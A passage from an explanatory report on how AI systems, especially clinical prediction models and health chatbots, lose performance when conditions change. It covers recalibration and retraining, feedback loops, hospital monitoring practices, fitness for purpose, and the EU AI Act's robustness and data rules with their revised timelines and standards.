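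The correction requires scores that were accurate probabilities in the original setting, and an estimate of the new prevalence. Under label shift, the operator can get this estimate from the share of patients who trigger an alarm:

π′ = (alarm rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, an alarm rate of 11.6% implies a prevalence of 2%. But if the new scanner raises the false alarm rate to 12%, the alarm rate becomes about 13.6% and the formula gives 4.5%, more than twice the true prevalence of 2%.

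The correction can also fail to fix a problem. In the example with two scanners, half of the slides were malignant both in training and at the third hospital, so the ratio of prior odds is 1 and the correction changes nothing. P(X|Y) did change, because benign slides came mostly from scanner B in training but from scanner A at the third hospital.

### Adapting and retraining

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to new, unlabelled inputs. One method recalculates the averages that a network uses to put its internal values on a common scale. If a new scanner makes every image brighter, subtracting the new average removes the difference. But suppose the area a disease affects has a brightness of 100 in healthy patients and 120 in ill ones, and the training average was 110. In a group of only ill patients, the new average is 120, and subtracting it makes them all look halfway between healthy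 and ill.

Another method adjusts the network to make its predictions on the new data more confident. This helps if most of the predictions are already right, but it can also make wrong predictions more confident, and an operator without labels cannot tell whether the adjustment has helped.

Local recalibration uses labelled cases to fit two numbers, a and b:

log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds)

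The correction for prevalence is the special case with b = 1 and a = log 0.082, or about −2.5. Recalibration can make the predicted risks match local outcomes on average. As long as b is positive, it does not change the ranking of patients, so it cannot improve the AUC. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which the predicted risks became less accurate while the ranking stayed fairly stable, which suits recalibration. But small hospitals may have too few cases to recalibrate reliably. If 20 of 1,000 local patients have the disease, the true prevalence could be anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.1%.

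Retraining can also improve the ranking, but the model may lose what it learned before. In Subasri and colleagues' simulation, retraining after a drift alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. Longer training made the model overfit and forget earlier patterns, and fine-tuning on more data from community hospitals made it perform worse at academic ones.

Subasri and colleagues report that retraining raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with an unchanged model. That figure is hard to believe. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing, but they report AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for its main groups of diagnoses.

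If drift follows a trend, a model may be able to extrapolate it. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) trained a model on millions of synthetic tables in which the relations between columns changed over time. Given dated, labelled rows from a new table, it predicts the labels of later rows. On 18 datasets, eight of them artificial, its average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternative. Extrapolation is unlikely to help with a sudden change, such as a new scanner.

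### When a good model looks bad

When people act on a correct warning and prevent the predicted outcome, the warning can be counted as a mistake. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* calls such a model a victim of its own success. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. A model raises alarms for 200 patients, including 80 of these 100, so it detects 80% of cases and 40% of its alarms are correct. Doctors treat everyone with an alarm and prevent half of the 80 deteriorations. The records then show 40 deteriorations among patients with alarms and 20 among the rest. Based on these records, the model seems to detect only 67% of cases, with 20% of its alarms correct, though its predictions are as good as before.

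Retraining on these records would teach the model that such patients are at lower risk. If doctors then treated fewer of them, the preventable deteriorations would return.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction:

true share of correct alarms = observed share − (change in the event rate caused by the model) / (share of patients with an alarm)

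In the example, the model lowered the event rate by 40 in 1,000, so the true share is 0.20 − (−0.04)/0.20 = 0.40. In the simulations, a model that increased the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points appeared to detect about 40% fewer cases than it did, and the share of correct alarms appeared about 65% too low.

The correction requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients can bias that estimate. A hospital could avoid this bias by withholding alarms for a random group of patients, but this might put those patients at risk.

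### How often hospitals check, and what they find

In a 2024 survey of American hospitals, 79% of those using predictive models said they evaluated or monitored at least some of them after introducing them, and 58% said they did so for all or most. These figures don't show how thorough the checks were. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, staff at most institutions described improvised methods. One official recalled that his centre had monitored no models about five years earlier and then began checking them once a year.

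Developers often leave monitoring after release to the hospitals. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the American regulator, the FDA, had a plan for such surveillance. Regulators encourage monitoring but, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, do not specify how to detect a decline in performance.

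Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of American hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share in 2024. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, early adopters tended to evaluate their predictive models less thoroughly than other hospitals did.

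Published results from monitoring are still rare. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 18 relevant studies, only a few of which monitored a system in live use. Most came from rich countries, and many were about radiology. Hospitals that publish such studies are probably better equipped than most, so their results may not be typical.

Studies have found mixed results. One linked false alarms to the scanner's make and flaws in the images. Another found clinically meaningful drift without an obvious fall in average performance, and a third found stable performance even though the clinical context had changed. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 model whose AUC stayed around 0.70 for 19 weeks, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74.

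Some failures had little to do with the model's accuracy. In one study that El Arab and colleagues describe, monitoring revealed errors in image routing. Measuring accuracy on the images a model receives cannot show that other images never reached it. The team changed the routing rules and replaced the model. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* predicts that some models will deteriorate beyond repair, so a hospital also needs a way to work without them.

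## When does weak robustness make a system unfit for its purpose?

An operator who learns that a system does worse under new conditions still has to decide whether to keep using it. That decision depends on whether the system is fit for its purpose, meaning that it does a stated job well enough for stated users in the conditions where they will use it.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that debates about the ethics of AI often assume that the systems work. They reviewed 283 reported cases, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology did harm. The cases show how many different ways systems can fail, but not how often released systems fail, because only failures were selected. A program meant to infer criminality from a face is unfit however robust it is, because the task is impossible. Other systems fail only after release, when conditions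 change or people use them in ways the designers did not plan for. The Las Vegas police, for example, used unsuitable pictures in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches, which made false matches more likely.

### Judging a system for a particular job

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) defines fitness more exactly in *Model Evaluation*. She writes mainly about scientific models, such as climate models, but intends her definitions for other tools too. On her account, a tool is adequate for a purpose in a context of use if people who use it in that context are very likely to achieve the purpose. How likely success has to be depends on what is at stake. The context includes the users, their method and the surrounding circumstances. One of her examples is a program that predicts whether a hurricane will raise the sea above a hazardous level within 48 hours. Its users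 are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who follow a set method, with working computers and in a climate like today's. If any of these conditions changes, the same program may no longer be adequate.

Whether weak robustness makes a system unfit depends on its purpose, which determines who will use it, under what conditions, and which errors they can tolerate. The system is fit if its errors stay within what those users can tolerate under those conditions. A test with other users or in other conditions supports fitness only if there is reason to think that the performance carries over to the intended use.

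Engineers cannot wait for a leak at a nuclear reactor to check their model of how radioactive material would spread, so they test it on other materials in other places. Parker calls such tests indirect. If the terrain there is simpler than the terrain around the reactor, success is only weak evidence that the model would work at the reactor. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a similar problem in machine learning, where researchers use benchmarks to justify claims that the benchmarks were not designed to support.

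Weak robustness makes it harder to judge from a test under different conditions whether a system is fit for its purpose, but it does not by itself make the system unfit. A robot that fails whenever its camera moves can be fit for a factory where the cameras never move. Robustness is also not enough to make a system fit, since random guessing is equally inaccurate when conditions change.

One objection to this view is that it counts users' faults against a good model. Parker replies that the model is inadequate only in that context, and that the best remedy may be to change the method or the circumstances rather than the model. Another objection is that evaluators can rarely be sure about so many factors at once. She answers that they can look for a related purpose that is easier to achieve and still useful.

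Fitness for purpose is harder to judge when the people who make something do not know what others will use it for. Wallis argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that when the people who generate data are separated from those who use it, fitness for purpose may not be a good standard of evaluation. Her example comes from research on microbes, but developers of foundation models are in a similar position because other companies adapt their models to jobs the developers may never hear of. Only the organisation that chooses the job can then judge whether the model is fit for it.

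### Stable accuracy, different usefulness

A system can become unfit for its purpose even if its accuracy does not change. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and raises none for 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). A hospital where 20% of patients have the disease passes the detector on to a clinic where 2% do. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in each place.

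| | Hospital (20% ill) | Clinic (2% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, alarm | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy, alarm | 80 | 98 |
| Ill, no alarm | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy, no alarm | 720 | 882 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 69% | 15.5% |
| Share of patients without an alarm who are ill | 2.7% | 0.2% |

The detector has the same accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in both places, so it is robust by any of these measures. But in the clinic it raises about 5.4 false alarms for each true one, compared with 0.44 in the hospital.

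Whether that makes the detector unfit depends on what follows an alarm. Let b be the benefit of a true alarm and c the harm of a false one. In the clinic, the alarms do more good than harm if 18b is larger than 98c, so b has to be more than about 5.4 times c. In the hospital, b only has to be more than about 0.44 times c. If an alarm leads to a second blood test, the detector may be worth using in both places. If it leads to a risky biopsy, and b is only three times c, the detector is fit for the hospital but not for the clinic.

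Moving the detector from the hospital to the clinic makes it better suited to another purpose. Suppose doctors want to send home every patient who doesn't trigger an alarm, and accept at most one ill patient per 100 sent home. The detector fails this requirement in the hospital, where 2.7% of these patients are ill, but meets it in the clinic, where 0.2% are. The clinic could also raise the cut-off or recalibrate the scores, though the detector would miss more ill patients with a higher cut-off.

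For impossible tasks, Raji and colleagues are right that a product's benefits and drawbacks need weighing only if it works, and that a product that does not work should not be on the market. In this example, however, nobody can tell whether the detector works for the clinic without first comparing the harm of its two kinds of error.

### A chatbot alone and a chatbot with a user

Changing the user can matter more than changing the patients. According to a poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues report a randomised trial of whether chatbots help such people. They asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student's sudden and very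 severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they considered relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four others listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

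When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and was significantly better at identifying relevant conditions, which it did in 47% of cases according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

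Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and only 38.7% of the conditions on users' final lists were correct. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

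Two common substitutes for human testing failed to predict these results. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions when participants using them scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, the simulated patients identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases and did well on different scenarios than people did.

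Comparing a model alone with a model helping a user is not quite fair, since the model alone gets a doctor's complete description of the case, which already contains the facts that matter. But collecting those facts is part of the job. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis that doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A test that supplies the facts therefore leaves out much of what a patient needs from a chatbot.

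The trial is limited as evidence about people who are really ill, because its participants were paid to play a role, and someone in pain might take more care or panic. The data also date from August to October 2024, and current models are far more capable. More medical knowledge alone could not have helped much with naming conditions, because the models in the trial already did this almost perfectly. Newer models might do better by asking more questions or giving one clear recommendation, but this would have to be tested with users.

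Most newer tests do not include users, and their results vary:

- ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care, according to a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues that *CARE-Bench* cites. In borderline cases, its advice also changed significantly when family or friends played down the symptoms.
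- GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), but chose the right level of urgency in only 45.5% of all 112 cases. It usually erred towards too much urgency.
- GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies among the ten simulated patients that Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, tested.
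- Newer models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. They had most trouble early in a case, when there was little information, which is when patients tend to ask.

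A doctor who worked on the trial writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. The tests above only partly support this view, since GPT-5 missed no emergencies in two of them. Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a more directly relevant Chinese trial, in which 6,360 participants assess common illnesses with the help of either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine.

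Chatbots may also be fit for an easier job, as Parker's advice suggests. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a tool in Google's health app that helps people prepare for an appointment, for example by collecting their questions and relevant medical history. A mistake in this preparation does less harm because the patient still sees a doctor.

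### Eye screening in Thailand

An earlier field study, described by Beede and colleagues at Google in 2020, found a similar gap between a model and its use. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Google had developed a system that detected this damage in photographs with sensitivity and specificity above 90%. The study examined how nurses used the system in 11 Thai clinics, where patients had previously waited up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs.

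In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images because their quality was too poor to grade. Many of these were taken in rooms that were too bright, since only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken. Under the study's rules, patients with rejected images had to see a specialist, often at a distant hospital, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist would review rejected images before any patient had to travel.

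The system remained accurate in use. In 2022, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published results for 7,651 patients at nine sites in Thailand's national screening programme. For disease that threatened sight, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for retina specialists who read the same images. The study ran from late 2018 to early 2020, overlapping with the fieldwork, so the system was accurate while bright rooms, slow connections and the referral rule were making it hard to use. Better training on clear photographs would not have solved these problems, but darker rooms and a different referral rule could have.

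### Can one validation be enough?

A successful external validation, such as a good result on data from another hospital, is evidence about how a model performs in one place and period. Buyers and researchers often call a model "validated" after such a result, as if it could then be used anywhere. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues rejected this in a 2023 article, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, because patients and methods of measurement vary between places and over time. In the same year, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argued that hospitals should replace external validation with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterwards.

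The earlier example of four hospitals shows how little a few external tests can establish. The model was 93%, 91% and 78% accurate at the three outside hospitals, with a mean of 87.3% and a standard deviation of 8.1 points. If these hospitals are a random sample and accuracies follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for the next hospital runs from about 47% to 100%. With 20 hospitals and the same mean and standard deviation, it would still run from about 70% to 100%. More external tests give a more precise estimate of how much accuracy varies between hospitals, but they don't show where a particular new hospital falls in that range.

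Local validation is difficult mainly because it is costly and cases are few. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the disease, which at a prevalence of 2% means testing 5,000 patients. A clinic that sees 1,000 patients a year would need five years to collect that data, and may have replaced its scanner by then. If it instead tests the detector on the 20 cases from one year and the detector finds 18, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

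Even so, a small test can rule out a severe drop in sensitivity. If the sensitivity had fallen to 50%, the chance of finding at least 18 of 20 cases would be about 1 in 5,000. The clinic can also combine its result with those from other sites. Suppose sensitivity at other sites averages 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the clinic's detector finds only 14 of 20 cases, or 70%. Weighting each figure by its precision gives an estimate of about 86%. But this assumes that the clinic resembles the other sites, which is in doubt, so a result that low is a reason to examine the six missed cases.

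Local data can also hide a fault, such as the Epic sepsis model's reliance on signs that doctors were already worried. External validation is still valuable because it cheaply rejects bad models before every hospital spends money testing them. It is better suited to deciding whether a model is worth trying than whether a particular hospital should rely on it. Before relying on a model, a hospital needs a local test, which should be larger when an error could do more harm.

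Some products reach patients with little evidence of either kind. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* included only four studies, all of tools that follow fixed rules rather than learn from data.

### When weak robustness is tolerable

The harm from weak robustness depends on four quantities:

expected extra harm per use = p × Δ × (1 − r) × c

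Here p is the share of uses in which conditions have changed, Δ is the resulting rise in the error rate, r is the share of the extra errors caught in time, and c is the harm done by an uncaught error. Suppose conditions change in 5% of 1,000 uses, the error rate in those uses rises by 20 percentage points, and reviewers catch 80% of the extra errors. Two of the ten extra errors then get through. That may be acceptable if an uncaught error wastes a few minutes, but not if it kills someone.

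Restricting where a system is used reduces p. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) gives the example of a robot that cannot recognise people, which may be acceptable in a place without people but not in a busy town square. The restriction has to hold in practice, and a warning in a manual may not be enough, as the unsuitable pictures in Las Vegas suggest. Having the system check its inputs, or putting the robot behind a locked gate, gives better protection.

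Errors do less harm when people can easily ignore or reverse them. Tan and colleagues give the example of an essay-scoring program whose slight inaccuracy matters less when it gives feedback on ungraded homework than when it marks a national examination. They add that people who can opt out, for example by asking for a human customer service agent, are less exposed to a system's mistakes. Small harms can still add up when a system affects many people, or when the same people suffer them repeatedly because the system misinterprets their dialect.

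Human review increases r only if reviewers can recognise a mistake and have the authority to correct it. In Idaho, a faulty formula cut state support for disabled people, and Raji and colleagues report that officials handling appeals felt unqualified to question its results. Reviewing alarms also doesn't help ill patients who never trigger one. In the clinic with a prevalence of 2%, doctors who checked every alarm could dismiss all 98 false ones and would still miss the two ill patients without an alarm. Reviewers who correct 80% of errors in normal conditions may do worse after a change, because blurred images or unusual patients are harder for people too.

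A system that refuses uncertain cases can reduce Δ, provided that its confidence still predicts its accuracy under the new conditions. There must also be another way to handle the refused cases. When the Thai system rejected a photograph, it avoided a possible misdiagnosis, but the patient might have to miss a day's work to see a specialist, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for that reason. The safety of refusal depends on the context of use as much as accuracy does. For example, stopping a driverless car may be safe in a car park but dangerous on a motorway.

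## What do laws and standards require?

The law, as well as buyers, can determine how robust a system has to be. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require companies to show, before they sell a system the Act classes as high-risk, that its data and performance suit the conditions of use. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. The company that puts a system on the market is its provider, and an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, is its deployer.

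### Data that suit the setting

*Article 10* sets the rules on data, and the version on the European Commission's website includes the amendments of July 2026. Under paragraph 4, the data for training, validation and testing must take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will work, as far as its intended purpose requires. For example, a provider of a pneumonia detector for outpatient clinics could hardly rely only on images of very ill inpatients taken with portable machines. The paragraph doesn't explain how the four kinds of setting differ.

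Paragraph 2 also requires providers to examine where their data came from, how people labelled them, what the data are supposed to measure and what gaps they have. The makers of a detector like the one trained at Mount Sinai would have to take account of the loose rule for labelling pneumonia in its training data.

The provider decides what the intended purpose is, so it can meet paragraph 4 either by collecting more varied data or by narrowing that purpose. A company with data from one type of scanner can sell its detector for use with that type of scanner only. This is reasonable if deployers respect the limit. Article 26 requires them to follow the instructions for use and, where they control the inputs, to ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.

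Article 42 adds a presumption that a system satisfies paragraph 4 if its training and test data reflect the setting of use. Such data can still contain shortcuts. The slides in the example of the two scanners would meet this condition for a system meant for those two hospitals, even though a detector could learn from them to rely on the scanner. Article 10 does require providers to look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, which could reveal the problem if someone thinks to check for the scanner's influence.

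### Performance throughout the system's life

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It does not set numerical levels. Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and under paragraph 3, providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe the robustness that users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it.

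Article 9 also requires providers to choose their measures and thresholds before testing. This prevents them from changing either to fit the results, but still lets them decide what to measure and what counts as passing. In the earlier example of four hospitals, a provider could still pass the model by applying its tolerance to the mean across hospitals.

Paragraph 4 of Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and paragraph 5 concerns attacks. The Act suggests backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but these mostly provide resilience rather than robustness. A second copy of a program helps when a computer breaks down, but it makes the same mistakes as the first copy on data from a new scanner.

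Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The intensive-care model whose successful alarms distorted its patients' records would need this protection if it kept learning from those records. It is less clear whether the rule covers a fixed model that the provider retrains once a year. Article 10 would at least apply to the retraining data, because it requires providers to look for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

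The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime after release, to check that it still meets the AI Act's requirements. This monitoring must be proportionate to the system's risks. It sets no minimum number of labelled cases and no threshold at which a decline in performance should lead to action. The provider may also depend on deployers for the data, and the duty excludes sensitive operational data from police forces. A provider of facial recognition might therefore never learn that officers were searching with unsuitable pictures.

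### When the duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The original date was 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring or law enforcement;
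- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk as products, or as safety components of products, under EU product law, such as medical devices.

According to the amendment, the rules were delayed because the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that are to supervise them. The amendment also made it voluntary to use the Commission's planned template for monitoring after release. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish the template, and publishing on that date would leave the first group of providers three months to use it.

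The amendment moved machinery, including factory robots, from the Act's main regime to the EU's law on machines. The Commission must add matching requirements for AI to that law, which are to apply by 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If one unit was sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed.

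This exemption depends on whether the system itself changes, but many of the failures described earlier came from changes in its environment. A hospital's new scanner alters the data but not the detector's design, so it would not bring an older detector under the Act. Retraining the detector on images from the new scanner might, if retraining counts as a significant design change. The exemption would then give providers a reason not to retrain an outdated model.

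### The European standards

Providers can show that they comply by following harmonised standards, which are voluntary technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities must presume that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible for most of this work, missed their first deadline of April 2025 and a later one. One harmonised standard was available in October 2026 and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

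| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In effect since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development in July 2026 |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |

The first standard sets out how providers should organise and document their work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard supports Article 17, on quality management, and applies to every sector. Complying with it does not show whether a detector will work at a new hospital.

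The standard on robustness is much further behind. In 2025, the plan was to cover accuracy and robustness in one document. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project list of the German standards body DIN, now shows robustness as a separate project with no draft. EN 18286 took about eleven months from the start of public consultation to its listing in the Official Journal, according to dates from CEN-CENELEC and Digital Policy Alert. At the same pace, public consultation on a robustness draft would have to start by about January 2027 for the standard to take effect before the first group of duties. The standard could more easily be ready for medical devices in August 2028.

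To save time, CEN and CENELEC have adopted a temporary measure that lets a draft standard skip the final vote if it receives a positive response in the consultation (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The committee then deals with any comments in the next version, so a known weakness could remain in the version that providers first use. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

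### What existing documents say about robustness

Two international standards already deal with the subject. ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part is the source of the "under any circumstances" definition quoted earlier. Tamponi and colleagues explain that it describes three ways to assess robustness:

- Statistical methods measure how far performance drops compared with undisturbed data.
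- Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds, but only under restrictive assumptions.
- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

The second part explains how to choose and apply formal methods. Such a method might prove that no change in brightness of up to 5% alters a network's answer for a given image. Formal methods are less useful for predicting how the network will perform at another hospital, because nobody can specify in advance every way its images will differ. A planned third part should cover attacks and distribution shift.

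ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a list of properties for judging an AI system. It defines performance as how well the system does its intended tasks, and lists several threats to robustness, including unseen, biased or invalid data, outside interference and environmental conditions. It does not specify how much loss of performance a hospital should accept. A new edition is in preparation.

The 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines robustness more modestly, as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". It also states that a system should do as little harm as possible in unexpected settings, and that organisations should document how far performance might fail to carry over beyond the conditions of development. Performance under a variety of circumstances is easier to test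 than performance under any circumstances, but organisations still choose the circumstances. The framework is voluntary and sets no thresholds.

### General rules or rules for each sector?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards are too vague because they require a system to be robust without specifying which changes to test, which measure to use or how much loss of performance is acceptable. A provider can then choose an easy test and comply only superficially. Tamponi and colleagues also point out that existing work on robustness deals almost entirely with neural networks and treats them as if they were all alike.

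The EU's own documents differ on how detailed standards should be. The Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a small number of general requirements, with rules for particular sectors only where strictly necessary, but it also wants the general requirements to be clear enough to apply to specific uses, according to Tamponi and colleagues, who doubt that standards can do both. The Commission's formal request to the standards bodies allows for more detail. Under the request, standards should, where relevant, contain specifications for particular uses, and should at least offer providers a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them.

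Their proposal has three layers. General standards would define terms, principles and the minimum evidence that every provider must present. Sector standards would list the changes that threaten robustness in each sector, with their causes and suitable countermeasures. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of current tests, benchmarks and experience, and providers could suggest new methods without waiting for the next edition of a standard. The repository would be for information only, so following its advice would not by itself create a legal presumption of compliance.

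A sector standard for pathology could require tests with several stains and scanners, and the studies of tissue slides strongly support such a requirement. But the standard could not settle every threshold, because even within one sector, the same detector was fit for a hospital but not for a clinic. Providers might also submit mostly favorable results to the repository, since they gain little by telling competitors and regulators where their systems failed. Tamponi and colleagues have not tried the scheme in practice.

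General rules cover products that fit no sector or several, such as a language model that one company uses for hiring and another for medical advice. They also let a provider switch to a better test when one appears, and they go out of date more slowly. A rule to test the changes that users are likely to meet would apply to an agent whose tools are renamed, while a detailed 2020 standard for image classifiers would not help. Sector standards could also take much longer to write, because dozens would be needed and CEN and CENELEC have struggled to finish even a limited set of general ones.

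A general standard could answer part of the criticism by specifying what a robustness claim must state, while leaving the content to the provider. It could require every provider to name the aspect of performance, the changes tested and the tolerance, and to report the result in each environment as well as the mean. A buyer would then see a large loss at a single hospital, whatever tolerance the provider had chosen. Sector standards would still be needed where buyers cannot judge whether the provider tested the right changes.

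### Agreeing on changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This discourages makers from retraining a model when conditions change. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan with each device. The maker may then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

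The FDA's guidance, completed in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, requires a plan to have three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version. The third assesses the benefits and risks. A plan for an X-ray detector might allow the maker to release a version retrained for new scanners only if its sensitivity stays above 88% at each of five test hospitals.

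Such a plan specifies the change, the measure and the threshold, which the general standards leave open. It covers only expected changes, and the device must keep its intended use. Article 43 of the AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.

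The FDA has been less specific about performance in real use. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that makers describe how they will monitor their devices. In September 2025, it requested public comments on how to measure performance in practice and how to detect and respond to drift, but the request set no requirements.

### Liability for defective software

If a system injures someone in the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 determines when its manufacturer must pay. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses and how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product's safety. Injured people do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless,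 but they generally have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software or updates under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The manufacturer would therefore remain responsible for an error like the one an update introduced into Waymo's handling of school buses, even if the original version had worked. The rule on missing updates might also cover a model that became unsafe because its surroundings changed, but no court has yet decided whether it does.

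The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A person who was refused a loan because a bank's model worked badly in a new region could not claim under it. If an injured person shows that a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes that the product was defective. Once Article 15 of the AI Act applies, courts may have to decide what an "appropriate" level of robustness is, even if the standards do not define it.
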